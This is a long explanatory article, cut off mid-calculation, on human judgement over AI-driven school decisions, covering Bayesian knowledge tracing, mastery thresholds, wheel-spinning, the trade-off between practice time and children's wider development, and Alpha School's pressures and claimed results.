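# Human judgement in AI-assisted school decisions: learning gains and children's wider development

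## What AI decides in schools, and what a human in the loop is

Adaptive systems are programs that use a pupil's data to choose or recommend the next task, level, pace or support. Schools used them for maths, spelling and reading well before chatbots, and newer AI tools are now also used in lesson planning and special education. A human in the loop is a named person who can change or stop a recommendation before it affects the pupil. How much that person adds depends on the decision and on what they know about the pupil that isn't in the program's data.

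In an invented example, a primary school's maths program recommends that a ten-year-old girl do 40 more minutes of practice a day. Her answers on fractions put her below the program's benchmark for her age, and the extra practice should raise her score in the summer test. Her teacher and her father can't show that the program is wrong about fractions, but both hesitate. Her teacher has seen her do fractions correctly on paper and noticed that she no longer puts her hand up. Her father hesitates because the practice would take time from her play with the children next door. Over a school year of 180 days, that adds up to 120 hours.

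### The decisions and the systems behind them

Settling on forty minutes a day is a medium-sized decision. Tutoring software makes many smaller ones in every session without anybody noticing, and schools make much larger ones to which a program may contribute only a number.

| Decision | Where the recommendation usually comes from | How long a mistake tends to last |
|---|---|---|
| The next exercise, or a hint inside it | Tutoring software, or a chatbot the pupil consults | Minutes |
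| The week's plan, or the daily amount of practice | Tutoring software, or a teacher's AI assistant | Days or weeks |
| A group or a course | Progress data on a teacher's dashboard, or an early-warning model | A term or a year |
| A repeated year, or a special-education plan | An early-warning model's risk score, or an AI assistant's draft | Years |

Tutoring software works within one subject at a time. In the OECD's *Personalisation of learning* (2021), Inge Molenaar, who studies learning technologies, sorts the software's adjustments by size: feedback on a step within a problem, the choice of the next problem, and the order of topics. Snappet, a program for primary schools, makes all three kinds of adjustment. At the time, 2,800 Dutch primary schools used it, 45% of the total. About 600,000 pupils in grades 6 to 12 used MATHia, an American maths program. Mindspark, from India, starts with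 a diagnostic test, looks for the misconception behind a pattern of errors and assigns remedial work on it.

Chatbots such as ChatGPT will answer a question about almost anything, but usually nobody has set them up around what a particular pupil is supposed to learn that week. The pupil decides what to ask and how much of the work to hand over. *AIED's Unfinished Mission* (2026), a position paper from the AI in education (AIED) research field, which builds tutoring programs, argues that chatbots and tutoring programs should not be grouped together. Decades of trials support the tutoring programs, whereas a chatbot lets a pupil skip the effort. One study it cites found that unrestricted access to ChatGPT was associated with much better practice work but worse exam scores. The distinction is real, though the paper's author belongs to the field and has an interest in drawing it.

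Early-warning models use records such as attendance, marks and behaviour reports to estimate the chance that a pupil will fail a course or drop out. A member of staff then has to decide what to do with the score, possibly without knowing what produced it. *Closing the loop* (2022), an article on the human role in educational AI, points out that a model may predict dropout while the mechanism stays hidden.

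AI assistants for teachers are mostly chatbots. The U.S. Department of Education's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Teaching and Learning* (2023) lists lesson plans, notes to families and the coordination of special-education plans among the jobs they could help with. The teacher still formally makes every decision, but in practice may be editing a draft rather than starting from the child's needs.

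Teachers have taken up AI tools faster than schools have set up checks on them. Brenan (2026), in *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*, reported for the polling company Gallup that 59% of US school educators had used AI tools over the previous year, and that 64% of those users felt the tools freed time for the most important parts of the job. *Only 7 per cent of international schools have a formal AI risk assessment* (Prospectus, 2026) reports a survey of 241 school leaders in 64 countries by ISC Research, a firm that studies international schools. Half the schools had officially adopted Google's Gemini, but 7% had a formal AI risk assessment and 2% kept a register of how they used AI. The leaders were rating their own schools. The tools they named are general ones, and no school had fully put personalised learning in place, so the survey is better evidence about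 chatbots and assistants than about programs like the one in the invented case.

### What a gain of 0.1 SD means

The maths program is meant to raise test scores. Researchers measure such gains in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. They take the average score of pupils who had the program, subtract the average of similar pupils who did not, and divide the difference by the SD. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.1 SD moves an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th, which is one place in a class of 25. A gain of 0.75 SD would move the same pupil to about the 77th percentile, and a gain of 2 SD to about the 98th.

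In 1984 Benjamin Bloom reported that pupils tutored one-to-one by an expert outscored conventionally taught pupils by 2 SD, and advocates of tutoring software have relied on the result ever since. Kurt VanLehn's 2011 re-analysis put the effect of human tutoring at about 0.75 SD, as Molenaar recounts in the OECD chapter. VanLehn also found that well-developed tutoring programs could do as well as human tutors, though only in narrowly defined subjects. An effect size doesn't show how many hours the gain took. It is also an average, so when the effect is 0.1 SD, some pupils will usually have gained a lot and some nothing.

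### Six levels of automation

The Society of Automotive Engineers grades self-driving cars from level 0 to level 5, and Molenaar adapted this scale for classroom software. The classroom version sets out who controls the organisation of learning at each level and who has to monitor it.

| Level | What the software does | Who controls | Who keeps watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Teacher only | Plays no part in organising the lesson | Teacher | Teacher |
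| 1. Teacher assistance | Supplies materials and shows pupils' progress on a dashboard | Teacher | Teacher |
| 2. Partial automation | Takes over particular tasks, such as choosing problems (Snappet) | Teacher, apart from those tasks | Teacher, at all times |
| 3. Conditional automation | Chooses problems, gives feedback on each step and alerts the teacher when a pupil stalls (MATHia) | Software, for a broad set of tasks | Teacher, ready to take over |
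| 4. High automation | Runs the learning within one subject (MathSpring, a maths tutor) | Software | Nobody, except in special cases |
| 5. Full automation | Runs the learning in every subject and situation | Software | Nobody |

In 2021 Molenaar placed most existing products at levels 1 to 3, and thought that full automation might never suit education. Level 3 depends heavily on the software detecting the conditions under which it works badly and alerting the teacher, who then finds out why the pupil is stuck. If the software misses the problem, the teacher may well miss it too, because there are 24 other children to look after.

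However, the scale grades how much the software does and leaves out how serious the consequences could be. A level 2 program that picks the wrong sum wastes two minutes, while a level 1 dashboard, which leaves the teacher in full control, can lead to a conversation that ends with a child repeating a year.

For any single decision, a school can have a person approve the recommendation beforehand, let the software act while a person watches and can step in, or let it act with nobody watching, which leaves people out of the loop. Only approval beforehand reliably puts a human in the loop in the strict sense. A teacher with a dashboard often sees a wrong exercise only after the child has begun it, and can change only what comes next. That is usually good enough for exercises, since approving every sum for 25 children would leave no time to teach. It works poorly for a move to a lower maths group,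 because the child has already moved and noticed the change by the time the teacher can step in.

The girl could be given the 40 minutes under any of these arrangements. If the program sends a request and waits, her teacher decides. If it lengthens her sessions and displays the new total, he is monitoring a decision the program has already made. An opt-out default falls between the two, because the extra practice starts on Monday unless he or her father declines it. Teachers who use tutoring software often feel pushed out of the loop, and Molenaar suggests this is one reason schools have been slow to adopt such software.

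### Where a person can enter the loop

The loop in "human in the loop" is a cycle, which *Closing the loop* divides into recording data, detecting patterns and adapting. The pupil's response then becomes new data, and the cycle starts again. In the invented case, the program recorded the girl's answers, classed a pattern in them as weakness in fractions, and recommended more practice. If she is tired when she practises and makes careless errors, the program records those too. Unless it can allow for tiredness, it will probably rate her weaker than before and recommend even more practice.

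Before any pupil logs on, developers decide what to record and which outcome the model should predict, and schools decide which product to buy. The U.S. Department of Education wanted teachers involved in both sets of decisions, as well as in lesson planning and moment-to-moment classroom work. Once the program is running, a teacher or parent can still correct the data, for example by pointing out that a pupil's brother used the tablet on Tuesday. They can also dispute the pattern or override the action, meaning reject or alter it.

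A person needs knowledge from outside the record to dispute the pattern. The Department gives the example of three pupils who make the same mathematical error. One has an eyesight problem, one misunderstands the concept, and one has just had a frustrating time in the playground. A program that has only their answers cannot tell these causes apart, and more practice makes sense for at most one of the pupils.

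Molenaar considers the move from diagnosis to action the hardest part to automate, because the possible responses are endless and the evidence on which of them works, and when, is thin. Even if the program is right that the girl is weak on fractions, there may be little evidence that 40 minutes would help her more than 15, or more than ten minutes with the teacher and a different explanation.

Neither the teacher nor the software is always right, and *Closing the loop* argues for using both. When they independently reach the same conclusion, it is more likely to be correct, and when they disagree, the disagreement may reveal an error that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. The article doesn't specify that the two judgements must be independent, but its argument depends on this, because a teacher who reads the dashboard before forming a view adds less than one who doesn't. The article also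 ties how much power the software should have to how harmful its errors would be. A system may wrongly class a pupil as unready for higher secondary school, which can close off a route through school, or wrongly predict that a pupil will pass, which means the pupil doesn't get help. How much to delegate therefore has to be decided case by case.

### The phrase in education policy, and an objection to it

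Engineers used the phrase "human in the loop" long before schools did. It became prominent in US education policy through the Department of Education's report of May 2023, which made it the first of seven recommendations. The Department had held four listening sessions in the summer of 2022, with more than 700 attendees, and described the idea as a clear favourite among them. It wanted teachers to stay "at the helm of major instructional decisions". It compared this to riding an electric bike, where the rider steers and the motor saves effort, and contrasted it with a robot vacuum, which works unattended. It urged particular care over course placement and disciplinary referrals, and acknowledged that a badly designed loop could give teachers more work. The advice had no legal force; binding duties of oversight come from laws such as the EU's AI Act.

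A handout summarising the U.S. Department of Education's report *AI and the Future of Teaching and Learning* went further than the report itself, stating that people must be in the loop "whenever AI is applied". The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to that breadth. In *The Department of Education Shouldn't Treat Human in the Loop...* (2023), Diebold pointed out that even a robot vacuum has a human who decides where and how it cleans, and that involving the human in the cleaning itself would defeat the purpose. On this view, much remedial and after-school work is similar, and requiring an adult to be involved throughout would take AI tutors away from children who have no adult at home to help with homework.

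Diebold's other example is Boston, where the school district used an algorithm from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to redesign its bus routes. Under the routes that people had drawn up, poorer and minority pupils had more of the early starts. The algorithm's plan spread the better start times evenly across the major racial groups, but the district dropped it after the public objected to a system that critics called opaque. The example doesn't quite work as an argument against human review, since no reviewer was checking the algorithm's decisions one by one, but it does show that a plan made by people can be less fair than one made by an algorithm.

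The two positions are closer than they look in the handout. The Department's report describes a hypothetical teacher who sits with a pupil for three of ten practice problems and leaves the software to help with the other seven, and Diebold accepts that people have a role in setting up the software. They disagree about whether a school should by default have to justify leaving a person out or putting one in. Diebold seems to have the stronger case on choosing the next exercise, because a parent who is at work can't approve a hint. The examples of the homework tutor and the buses give no reason to leave a person out of decisions about course placement or repeating a year. Forty extra minutes a day is a harder case, because each session is practice that Diebold would leave to the software, but together the sessions take 120 hours, a large part of a ten-year-old's year.

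## How an adaptive system arrives at a recommendation

A maths program uses a pupil's answers to estimate whether the pupil understands fractions. Developers split the subject into small skills, such as adding fractions with the same denominator, and label each problem with the skill it exercises. After each answer, the program updates its estimate of the probability that the pupil knows that skill. It keeps giving the pupil problems on the skill until the estimate reaches a mastery threshold, often 0.95, and then moves the pupil on to the next skill.

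### From an answer to an estimate

Many programs use Bayesian knowledge tracing to update their estimates of what a pupil knows. *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor* (1992) describes an early version, in a program that taught students to write short pieces of code and kept a separate probability that the student knew each of several hundred programming rules. Corbett and Anderson (1994), in *Knowledge tracing*, gave the method the form that developers still use. Newer models predict a pupil's next answer more accurately, but Zhang, Vanacore and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Mastery is Enough Mastery?*, explain that the older method is still used because its estimates are easy to interpret and teachers can use them.

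The method treats a skill as either known or unknown, with nothing in between, and needs four numbers for each skill:

- the prior, p: the probability that the pupil knew the skill before the first problem (here 0.30)
- the learning rate, r: the chance that a pupil who doesn't know the skill picks it up while doing one problem (0.10)
- the guess rate, g: the chance of a right answer without knowing the skill (0.20)
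- the slip rate, s: the chance of a wrong answer despite knowing it (0.10)

These values are invented but ordinary. When Zhang, Vanacore and colleagues fitted the model to real answers, they allowed guess and slip rates of up to 0.30, priors of up to 0.50 and learning rates of up to 0.10.

Pradhan, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *StanBKT*, write out the update in full. In simpler notation, the program first revises p in the light of the answer:

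after a right answer, p* = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g]

after a wrong answer, p* = ps / [ps + (1 − p)(1 − g)]

The top of each fraction is the chance that the pupil knows the skill and gives this answer. The bottom is the chance of the answer from any pupil, whether or not they know the skill. The program then allows for the possibility that the pupil has just learned something:

new p = p* + (1 − p*)r

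For a first right answer, the top of the fraction is 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27 and the bottom is 0.27 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.41, which gives 0.66. The learning step adds a tenth of the remaining 0.34, so the estimate after one problem is 0.69. The table continues the calculation for a pupil who gets three problems right and for one who gets the third wrong.

| Problem | Answer | Estimate before | After weighing the answer | After the learning step |
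|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| 2 | Right | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 3 | Right | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 3, other pupil | Wrong | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| 4, other pupil | Right | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 5, other pupil | Right | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Three right answers take the first pupil past 0.95. The second pupil's mistake costs two extra problems, which seems reasonable for a single error.

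The order of the answers matters too. With the same four numbers, a pupil who gets three problems wrong and then three right finishes just above 0.95, while one who alternates right and wrong for six problems finishes at about 0.30. Both got half the problems right, so a program that only counted the percentage correct would treat them alike, although the first has probably learned the skill and the second probably hasn't.

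The 0.95 threshold is the estimated probability that a pupil knows the skill, not the share of answers they get right. In this example, a pupil at the threshold should get about 87% of problems right, because even pupils who know the skill get one in ten wrong.

The estimate also depends on assumptions that a teacher won't see on a dashboard. *Sparse Binary Representation Learning for Knowledge Tracing* (2025) notes that the standard version assumes pupils never forget a mastered skill and treats each skill as independent of the others. Pradhan and colleagues include forgetting as an option. They also point out that most software for fitting the model gives a single best value for each number, with no margin of error, even though quite different values may fit the same answers equally well. The choice of values can change what the pupil does next. If the guess rate is 0.30 instead of 0.20,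 three right answers raise the estimate only to 0.946, and the pupil gets another problem.

The model also has only one slip rate for each skill. If the girl in the invented case slips more often than that rate, the calculation counts the extra errors as evidence that she doesn't know fractions. Her correct work on paper isn't in the data, so it can't offset those errors.

### How high to set the threshold

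Corbett and Anderson used a threshold of 0.95, and much of the software built since has done the same, though some developers have used 0.80, 0.90 or a different value for each topic. In a 2017 simulation study, summarised by Zhang, Vanacore and colleagues, Pelánek and Řihák looked for the thresholds that came closest to stopping practice at the moment of learning. The best values ran from 0.90 to 0.97, depending on the skill.

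Pupils move on unprepared if the threshold is too low and overpractise if it is too high. *Simulating Learners' Task-Selection Strategies and System Constraints in Mastery Learning* (2026) defines overpractice as continued practice of skills a pupil has already mastered. It can happen even with a sensible threshold, because one problem often exercises several skills and the pupil may need practice in only one of them. Research on an early geometry tutor found that overpractice could take up as much as 58% of practice in a badly tuned program. In the simulations in *Optimizing Mastery Learning by Fast-Forwarding Over-Practice Steps* (2025), skipping the steps a pupil had already mastered cut overpractice by up to a third.

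Zhang, Vanacore and colleagues argue that some of this practice may be useful because it prepares pupils for the next topic. They studied Rori, a maths tutor that pupils in several African countries use through WhatsApp, with data from 543 pupils and 5,039 short lessons of up to ten problems. They estimated each pupil's knowledge at the end of a lesson and compared it with the pupil's performance in the next one. Pupils who finished with an estimate of 0.98 or above got 83% of the next lesson's problems right, against 69% for those who finished between 0.95 and 0.98. Adjusting for differences between pupils and between lessons reduced this gap to about four percentage points.

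The Rori paper suggests that 0.98 may be a better threshold, but notes that it can't establish cause. Rori didn't require students to reach a threshold before moving on, so those who reached 0.98 may simply have been better at maths or more careful. The comparison is also limited because only 229 lessons ended between 0.95 and 0.98, compared with 4,140 at 0.98 or above.

A randomised experiment gives a better idea of what the extra practice itself does. In *Using a Randomized Experiment to Compare Mastery Learning Thresholds*, Matayoshi, Cosyn and colleagues tested two rules in ALEKS, a program their employer sells to schools and colleges. ALEKS scores practice on each topic. A right answer earns one point, or two if it directly follows another right answer, and a wrong answer usually loses one. The stricter rule required five points, which a student can earn with three right answers in a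 row, and the looser rule required three, which a student can earn with two in a row. From April 2023 to November 2024, the program assigned one of the two rules at random for a tenth of the topics that students started. It later added extra questions on some of the mastered topics to progress tests, to check whether students could still do them.

In the first week, students who had learned a topic under the stricter rule were just under three percentage points more likely to answer correctly. After six weeks, when students under either rule could do about 60% of the topics, the advantage was between one and two points. In primary maths, the advantage began at about four points and fell to about two. Students took an average of 6.6 minutes per topic under the stricter rule, compared with 5.1 under the other. Over 100 topics, they would spend two and a half extra hours and remember one or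 two more topics after six weeks.

Even this may overstate the benefit of the stricter rule. Students mastered 79% of the topics they started under it and 81% under the looser one, so those who met the stricter rule were probably a slightly stronger group. Students who began a topic with a wrong answer gained more, over four points at first, but their gain also shrank with time. Matayoshi and colleagues conclude that ALEKS could reserve the stricter rule for topics that students tend to forget.

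The experiment didn't test whether extra practice on one topic helps with the next, so the two studies measured different things. But only the experiment varied the amount of practice at random, and it found a small benefit that faded. A school would need a better reason than the Rori result to hold every pupil to 0.98.

### How a stricter rule escalates

Some programs require a number of right answers in a row instead of calculating probabilities. This makes little difference when the required streak is short, but as it gets longer the amount of practice grows very quickly, and fastest for pupils who make occasional mistakes.

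Suppose a pupil gets each problem right with probability a, whatever happened on the one before, and a wrong answer sets the count back to zero. The expected number of problems needed for n right answers in a row is

(1/aⁿ − 1) / (1 − a)

| Right answers required in a row | Expected problems at 95% accuracy | Expected problems at 85% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 13 | 27 |
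| 20 | 36 | 165 |

The requirement of 20 is made up for illustration and isn't any vendor's actual rule. Under it, a pupil with 85% accuracy does more than four times as many problems as one with 95%. At a problem a minute, the pupil with 95% accuracy would finish the skill in 36 minutes, while the pupil with 85% would need two and three-quarter hours, or about four of the girl's 40-minute sessions.

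The slower pupil may already have mastered the skill. In the knowledge-tracing example, a pupil who has mastered the skill still slips on one answer in ten, and would need 72 problems on average to get 20 right in a row. One typing mistake on the nineteenth problem sends the pupil back to zero, whereas in the knowledge-tracing table one mistake set the pupil back two problems. If accuracy falls as the pupil tires, the session becomes longer still.

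### Wheel-spinning

A pupil can also do problem after problem without learning anything. Researchers call this wheel-spinning, after a car stuck in snow. A program whose only rule is to continue until mastery will keep giving that pupil more problems.

Knowledge tracing assumes that every problem gives the pupil some chance of learning the skill. With a learning rate of 0.10, the model implies that 88% of pupils who start without the skill will have learned it after 20 problems. It makes no allowance for a pupil who can't learn it by working through problems, perhaps because they never understood something the skill builds on. If a pupil gets all 20 wrong, the estimated probability that they have the skill settles at about 0.11, and the system recommends another problem.

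How common wheel-spinning appears to be depends heavily on how researchers define it. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Early Detection of Wheel Spinning*, compared two definitions on data from two algebra sections of MATHia and from a geometry tutor. One counts a pupil as wheel-spinning on a skill after ten attempts without three right answers in a row. The other counts a pupil as wheel-spinning if they have not reached mastery by the time the model's predictions stop changing. In one algebra section the first definition flagged 6.6% of cases and the second 24.2%, while in the other algebra section both flagged under 3%. Of the cases flagged by at least one definition, between 14% and 42% were flagged by both. So when a dashboard labels a child as wheel-spinning, the same child might well not meet another definition.

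Still, a program can flag a case before a student gives 20 wrong answers. In the same study, a simple model using only the percentage of right answers found 77% of the cases after four steps, and 94% of the cases it flagged were correct by the second definition. Detection under the first definition was generally worse, and the first three answers were of little use. *Early Detection of Wheel-Spinning in Cognitive Tutors* also used only answer sequences and caught about 75% of cases by the fifth attempt.

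Deciding what a pupil who is stuck should do instead is harder. *Ten Years of Research on Intelligent Educational Games* (2018) describes a policy for spelling and maths games that can keep a pupil on a skill, go back to an earlier one, go forward, or stop the training when the pupil is not making progress. ALEKS suggests another topic after five wrong answers in a row. Cognitive Tutor, the forerunner of MATHia, sets a maximum number of problems for each section and then moves the pupil on, whether or not they have mastered it. Teachers can also move pupils themselves.

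The evidence that moving pupils on without mastery harms them is weak. Sales and Pane (2017), in *The Role of Mastery Learning in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, studied the practice using data from a randomised trial of Cognitive Tutor in American high schools. Excluding cases in which a teacher stepped in, the software moved pupils on from 18% of the sections they worked through before they had mastered them. The program may have helped pupils who were often moved on more than it helped others, but those pupils also differed in other ways, so being moved on may not be the reason.

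Continuing also has risks. *Persistence is not Always Productive*, advice from the American maths platform ASSISTments, warns that a pupil who lacks the groundwork may repeat a mistake until it becomes a habit, and may become less willing to persist with other work. If the girl's trouble with fractions comes from something she missed two years ago, another 40 minutes a day of the same problems could have both effects.

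### Why practice crowds out what nobody measures

A mastery threshold determines when a program stops giving a child practice on one skill. It doesn't determine how much of the child's day practice should take, because there is usually another skill to practise. Pupils who learn slowly also get the most practice. *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (2026) notes that adaptive programs give students extra practice on the skills they do badly, while faster learners make fewer attempts. To recommend a daily amount, a program needs another rule, and an obvious one is to choose the amount that raises the test score most.

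Let T be the child's free time in a day and t the part spent on practice. L(t) is the learning that the test will measure, and L′(t) is what one more minute of practice adds to it. A program that maximises L(t) alone should keep adding minutes until another minute adds nothing (L′(t) = 0) or the free time runs out (t = T).

Now let D(T − t) be what the child gains in wider development, meaning health, friendships, independence and interests, from the time left over. If a parent gives this a weight w relative to the test, the quantity to maximise becomes L(t) + w·D(T − t). Provided both kinds of gain diminish with time, and the best answer is neither no practice nor nothing but practice, the right place to stop is where

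L′(t) = w·D′(T − t)

At that point, the last minute of practice is worth as much as the minute of play it replaces. If w is above zero and free time is still worth something, practice stops earlier than before. Leaving D out of the calculation has the same effect as setting w to zero, even if the first program contains no judgement that play is worthless.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this could change the girl's 40 minutes. Say she has two free hours a day. The first minute of extra practice is worth one unit, and the value of each further minute falls steadily to nothing at 40. Losing the first minute of play does almost no harm, since she has plenty, but the harm from each further minute rises steadily and would reach one unit if she had no free time left. A program that considers only the test recommends 40 minutes. With w = 1 it recommends 30 minutes, and with w =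 3 it recommends 20. The 20-minute plan keeps three-quarters of the test gain, because the last minutes of practice add so little.

The general result behind this comes from economics. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked how an employer should pay someone whose job has several parts, only some of which are easy to measure. Paying for the measured part makes people work harder at it but draws time and attention away from the rest. They showed that the harder it is to measure the competing activities, the weaker the reward for the measured one should be. In some cases, a fixed wage with no performance pay is best.

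One of Holmstrom and Milgrom's main examples was the dispute over paying teachers by test scores. Critics feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking in order to teach the basic skills on the test. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) went further, concluding that firms should typically avoid strong financial incentives. A developer who gives software a test score as its only objective faces much the same problem as an employer who pays for only one of five tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom also discussed limiting the time spent on competing activities instead of changing the reward. A school can do this by capping daily practice at 20 minutes, without having to assign a numerical value to friendship.

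The model has an important weakness when applied to children, because it assumes that learning and development always compete for time. If the extra practice leads the girl to start putting her hand up again, some of that time counts towards both, and the calculation above overstates what she loses by practising. It understates the loss if she comes to dread maths, because she then loses more than the play time.

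A poor measure causes a separate problem, even when nothing else competes for the time. An article in Education Next gives the example of schools that spend three weeks each spring on test preparation, which raises scores but builds few lasting skills. Here L is wrong, and adding D to the calculation won't correct it.

### Models that predict and assistants that draft

Early-warning models and language-model assistants work differently. An early-warning model's risk score is a forecast based on similar pupils. The model may have no objective for the child, and a high score doesn't show which intervention would help. A language-model assistant drafts a plausible answer to a request. If a teacher asks for a plan to improve a pupil's fractions, it may well suggest daily practice without having estimated how much the practice would help or what it would displace. Any goal for the child has to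 come from the teacher's request or the developer's instructions.

In *Predicting Long-Term Student Outcomes from Short-Term EdTech Log Data*, Gao, Leon and colleagues (2024) used records from a reading game in Uganda and two American maths programs, MATHia and iReady, to predict pupils' scores on external tests taken months later. Predictions based on only two to five hours of use were about as good as those based on the full records. The most useful predictors were simple measures, such as the percentage of problems a pupil got right and the average number of attempts at each.

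The predictions were best for pupils at the very top and bottom and poor for those in the middle. For MATHia, 74% of the pupils the model flagged as not on track later missed the passing standard, but the model flagged only 44% of all the pupils who missed it. A school that helped only the flagged pupils would have left out more than half of those who needed help.

A test at the start can predict final scores better than the short records do. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Role of Intelligent Tutors in K-12 Education* (2025), a news article from the institute that helped to fund the work, describes the records as about as predictive as a separate pre-test. That was roughly true of the reading game. For iReady, however, the pre-test alone accounted for up to 66% of the variation in final scores, while three hours of records accounted for about 41% at most. Gao and colleagues call for further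 validation before anyone uses such predictions for important interventions.

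## Recognising an aggressive recommendation

An aggressive intervention seeks a gain on a measured outcome in a way that takes much of a child's time, raises pressure sharply or is hard to reverse. It can look like a mild one on a dashboard, because 40 extra minutes of maths and five extra minutes each take up one line. A teacher or parent can tell them apart by asking six questions. The examples in the table are invented.

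| Question | An aggressive plan | A milder plan |
|---|---|---|
| How much time does it take, and from what? | 40 minutes a day, out of play with the children next door | 15 minutes a day, within the school's maths lesson |
| How sharply does it raise the pressure? | A new target every day, on a chart the whole class can see | A weekly target that only the pupil and the teacher see |
| Do rewards or penalties hang on it? | Pupils who miss the target lose Friday games | Nothing depends on the target |
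| Does it label the child? | A red flag for maths that next year's teacher will see too | A note about fractions that the teacher deletes at the end of term |
| How hard is it to undo? | A repeated year | A three-week trial that ends unless someone renews it |
| Does failure trigger more of the same? | A missed benchmark adds 20 minutes to the next session | After a missed benchmark, the teacher finds out why |

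A plan can be aggressive and still be right. A seven-year-old who can't read may need an hour of help a day, even if it comes out of art and playtime. The answers show how much the child would lose under the plan, and so how good the evidence for it should be. The question about failure matters most when a pupil keeps practising a skill without mastering it (wheel-spinning) or must get many answers right in a row to move on.

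It also helps to ask how much of the day all the programs take together. Most cover one subject, so 20 minutes of maths, 20 of reading and 15 of spelling may each look moderate but together take 55 minutes of the child's day. The actual total can also exceed the plan. Houston's school district is trying out software from Alpha School, a private school chain, in two district schools. *Wealthy parents pay $75,000 for Alpha’s two-hour AI school day* (Arshad, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that the district's superintendent told The New York Times that pupils had spent more time on the apps than planned, which cut into other activities.

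### Alpha School

Alpha's own schools rely on the software far more heavily. *What if I told you this school had no teachers?*, a 2026 CNN report by Serfaty, Gaudino and Robertson, describes a morning in which pupils work on laptops with an AI tutor. They have four 30-minute sessions in maths, science, social studies and language, plus 20 minutes on skills such as test-taking. They spend the rest of the day in workshops on subjects such as financial literacy and communication. There is officially no homework.

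The adults in Alpha's classrooms are called "guides". They need a bachelor's degree in any field, and their job is to motivate pupils. If a pupil is stuck, the guide encourages them to work it out, often with a YouTube link or a Google search. Alpha told CNN that pupils also have access to qualified specialists for handwriting, reading and diverse learners. Its online platform tracks each pupil's progress daily, and the school uses this data to measure performance.

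Alpha opened its second school in 2022 in Brownsville, Texas, on the Mexican border. In documents from the 2023–24 school year, about half a dozen families there raised concerns about the teaching and about the anxiety caused by the school's culture and the software's targets. At a meeting with staff in 2023, parents said that some children were staying up late or putting in extra hours on the apps to improve their metrics, which sometimes ended in anxiety and tears. In a text group, parents wrote that the school was pressing children into activities they didn't want to do, in the name of building grit.

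Jessica Lopez hoped that her elder daughter, who is autistic and had always done well academically, would benefit from working at her own pace. Both daughters met their targets, but Lopez saw them lose their curiosity and become preoccupied with metrics. After two years she moved them to a public school, where she says she discovered that they had fallen behind.

That last point rests on their mother's account, without test scores, and the two schools may have covered different topics. Still, a child can meet every target and be behind, because the targets are a proxy measure. In Scientific American's *Alpha School wants AI to teach a billion kids. Should it?*, Greg Kestin, who led a trial of AI tutoring at Harvard, warns of "brittle knowledge". Pupils who learn and take tests under similar conditions may do well on those tests but be unable to use what they know elsewhere. The article also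 reports that Alpha's pupils spend more than two hours with the tutor if they miss their benchmarks, which is the escalation in the table's last row.

Alpha denies any link between its schools and anxiety. It told CNN that Brownsville had started as a hybrid of school and homeschooling, that this had been "confusing and ineffective", and that the apps, goals and workshops had all changed since. Alpha considers it unfair to judge the present school by those years. That is a reasonable point about the present school, but a September 2026 investigation by The Texas Tribune and ProPublica found that Alpha's leaders had also cited Brownsville as evidence of success when applying to open publicly funded charter schools. One leader told Texas officials that scores across the grades had risen from 30% to 80% mastery, though Alpha's published report showed this only for second graders.

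Other families at the same school were happy. Jennifer Gabler, a midwife and former maths teacher, enrolled her three children at Brownsville in March 2023, before most of the complaints, and they are still there. She told CNN that her youngest went "from zero to 100" in reading within four or five weeks and chose to do more at home. Gabler thinks improvements to the apps have since reduced stress. She would still like a teacher who knows the material to step in when a child needs help, and she accepts that the school won't suit every family. Her account doesn't contradict Lopez's, since children may respond very differently to the same daily target.

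### What the software set and what the school added

Some of the pressure at Alpha comes from the software's targets and some from the prizes the school attaches to them. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Review* (2025), an anonymous parent's account on a blog, lets readers separate the two at the GT School, Alpha's campus for gifted pupils near Austin. The parent has three children there and is largely delighted with the school.

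The software there gave each child a daily list of eight to twelve required lessons, which the children called their "minimums". It repeated questions they had missed and told them to book a video call with a remote teacher if they kept struggling. Most of the lessons came from IXL, a practice program that many ordinary schools use.

The school also paid children in "GT bucks", worth 10 cents each. A child who finished the minimums earned about ten, as long as they got at least 80% of the problems right. Children earned more for doing extra lessons and for finishing in school time instead of at home. They got a further bonus if the whole class finished on time, which gave classmates a reason to mind when one child was slow. A child who pushed hard could make about $2 a day.

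Before joining, the parent had tried an hour of IXL a day at home, and it was a fight every time. Once lessons earned bucks, the children asked for a wifi hotspot in the park so they could do more. Alpha has also tested the software with homeschooled children, who had no guides, classmates or such rewards. By the school's own measure, they learned at about the normal rate, compared with 2.6 times that rate at its campuses. This suggests that the software accounts for less of the gain than Alpha implies in its advertising, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the rewards, because the guides and classmates were missing too.

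The GT School's rules can't show what kept children up at night in Brownsville, a different campus in an earlier period. Brownsville also had prizes. Gabler mentions film days, trampoline trips, and sometimes money or funding for trips abroad. A parent there could have objected to the prizes but not the lessons, or the other way round.

Paying children to learn isn't necessarily harmful. The GT parent cites experiments by the economist Roland Fryer in which paying children $2 per book led them to read 40% more, and they kept reading more than the comparison group after the payments stopped. Paying for higher test scores had no effect, apparently because children didn't know how to earn the money. However, Schiffres, in *AI in education*, cites decades of experiments in which badly designed rewards weakened children's own motivation. Alpha's payments for lessons are closer to Fryer's payments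 for books, but a daily payment for a fixed quota also strengthens the incentive, described by Holmstrom and Milgrom, to focus on the measured task.

### Alpha's results

Alpha says its pupils learn twice as fast as their peers. The claim relies on the Measures of Academic Progress (MAP), a standardised test that adapts to the pupil's answers and that many American schools use. Piper (2026), in *Why parents love a school with bogus numbers*, explains the calculation:

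growth = points gained / points expected

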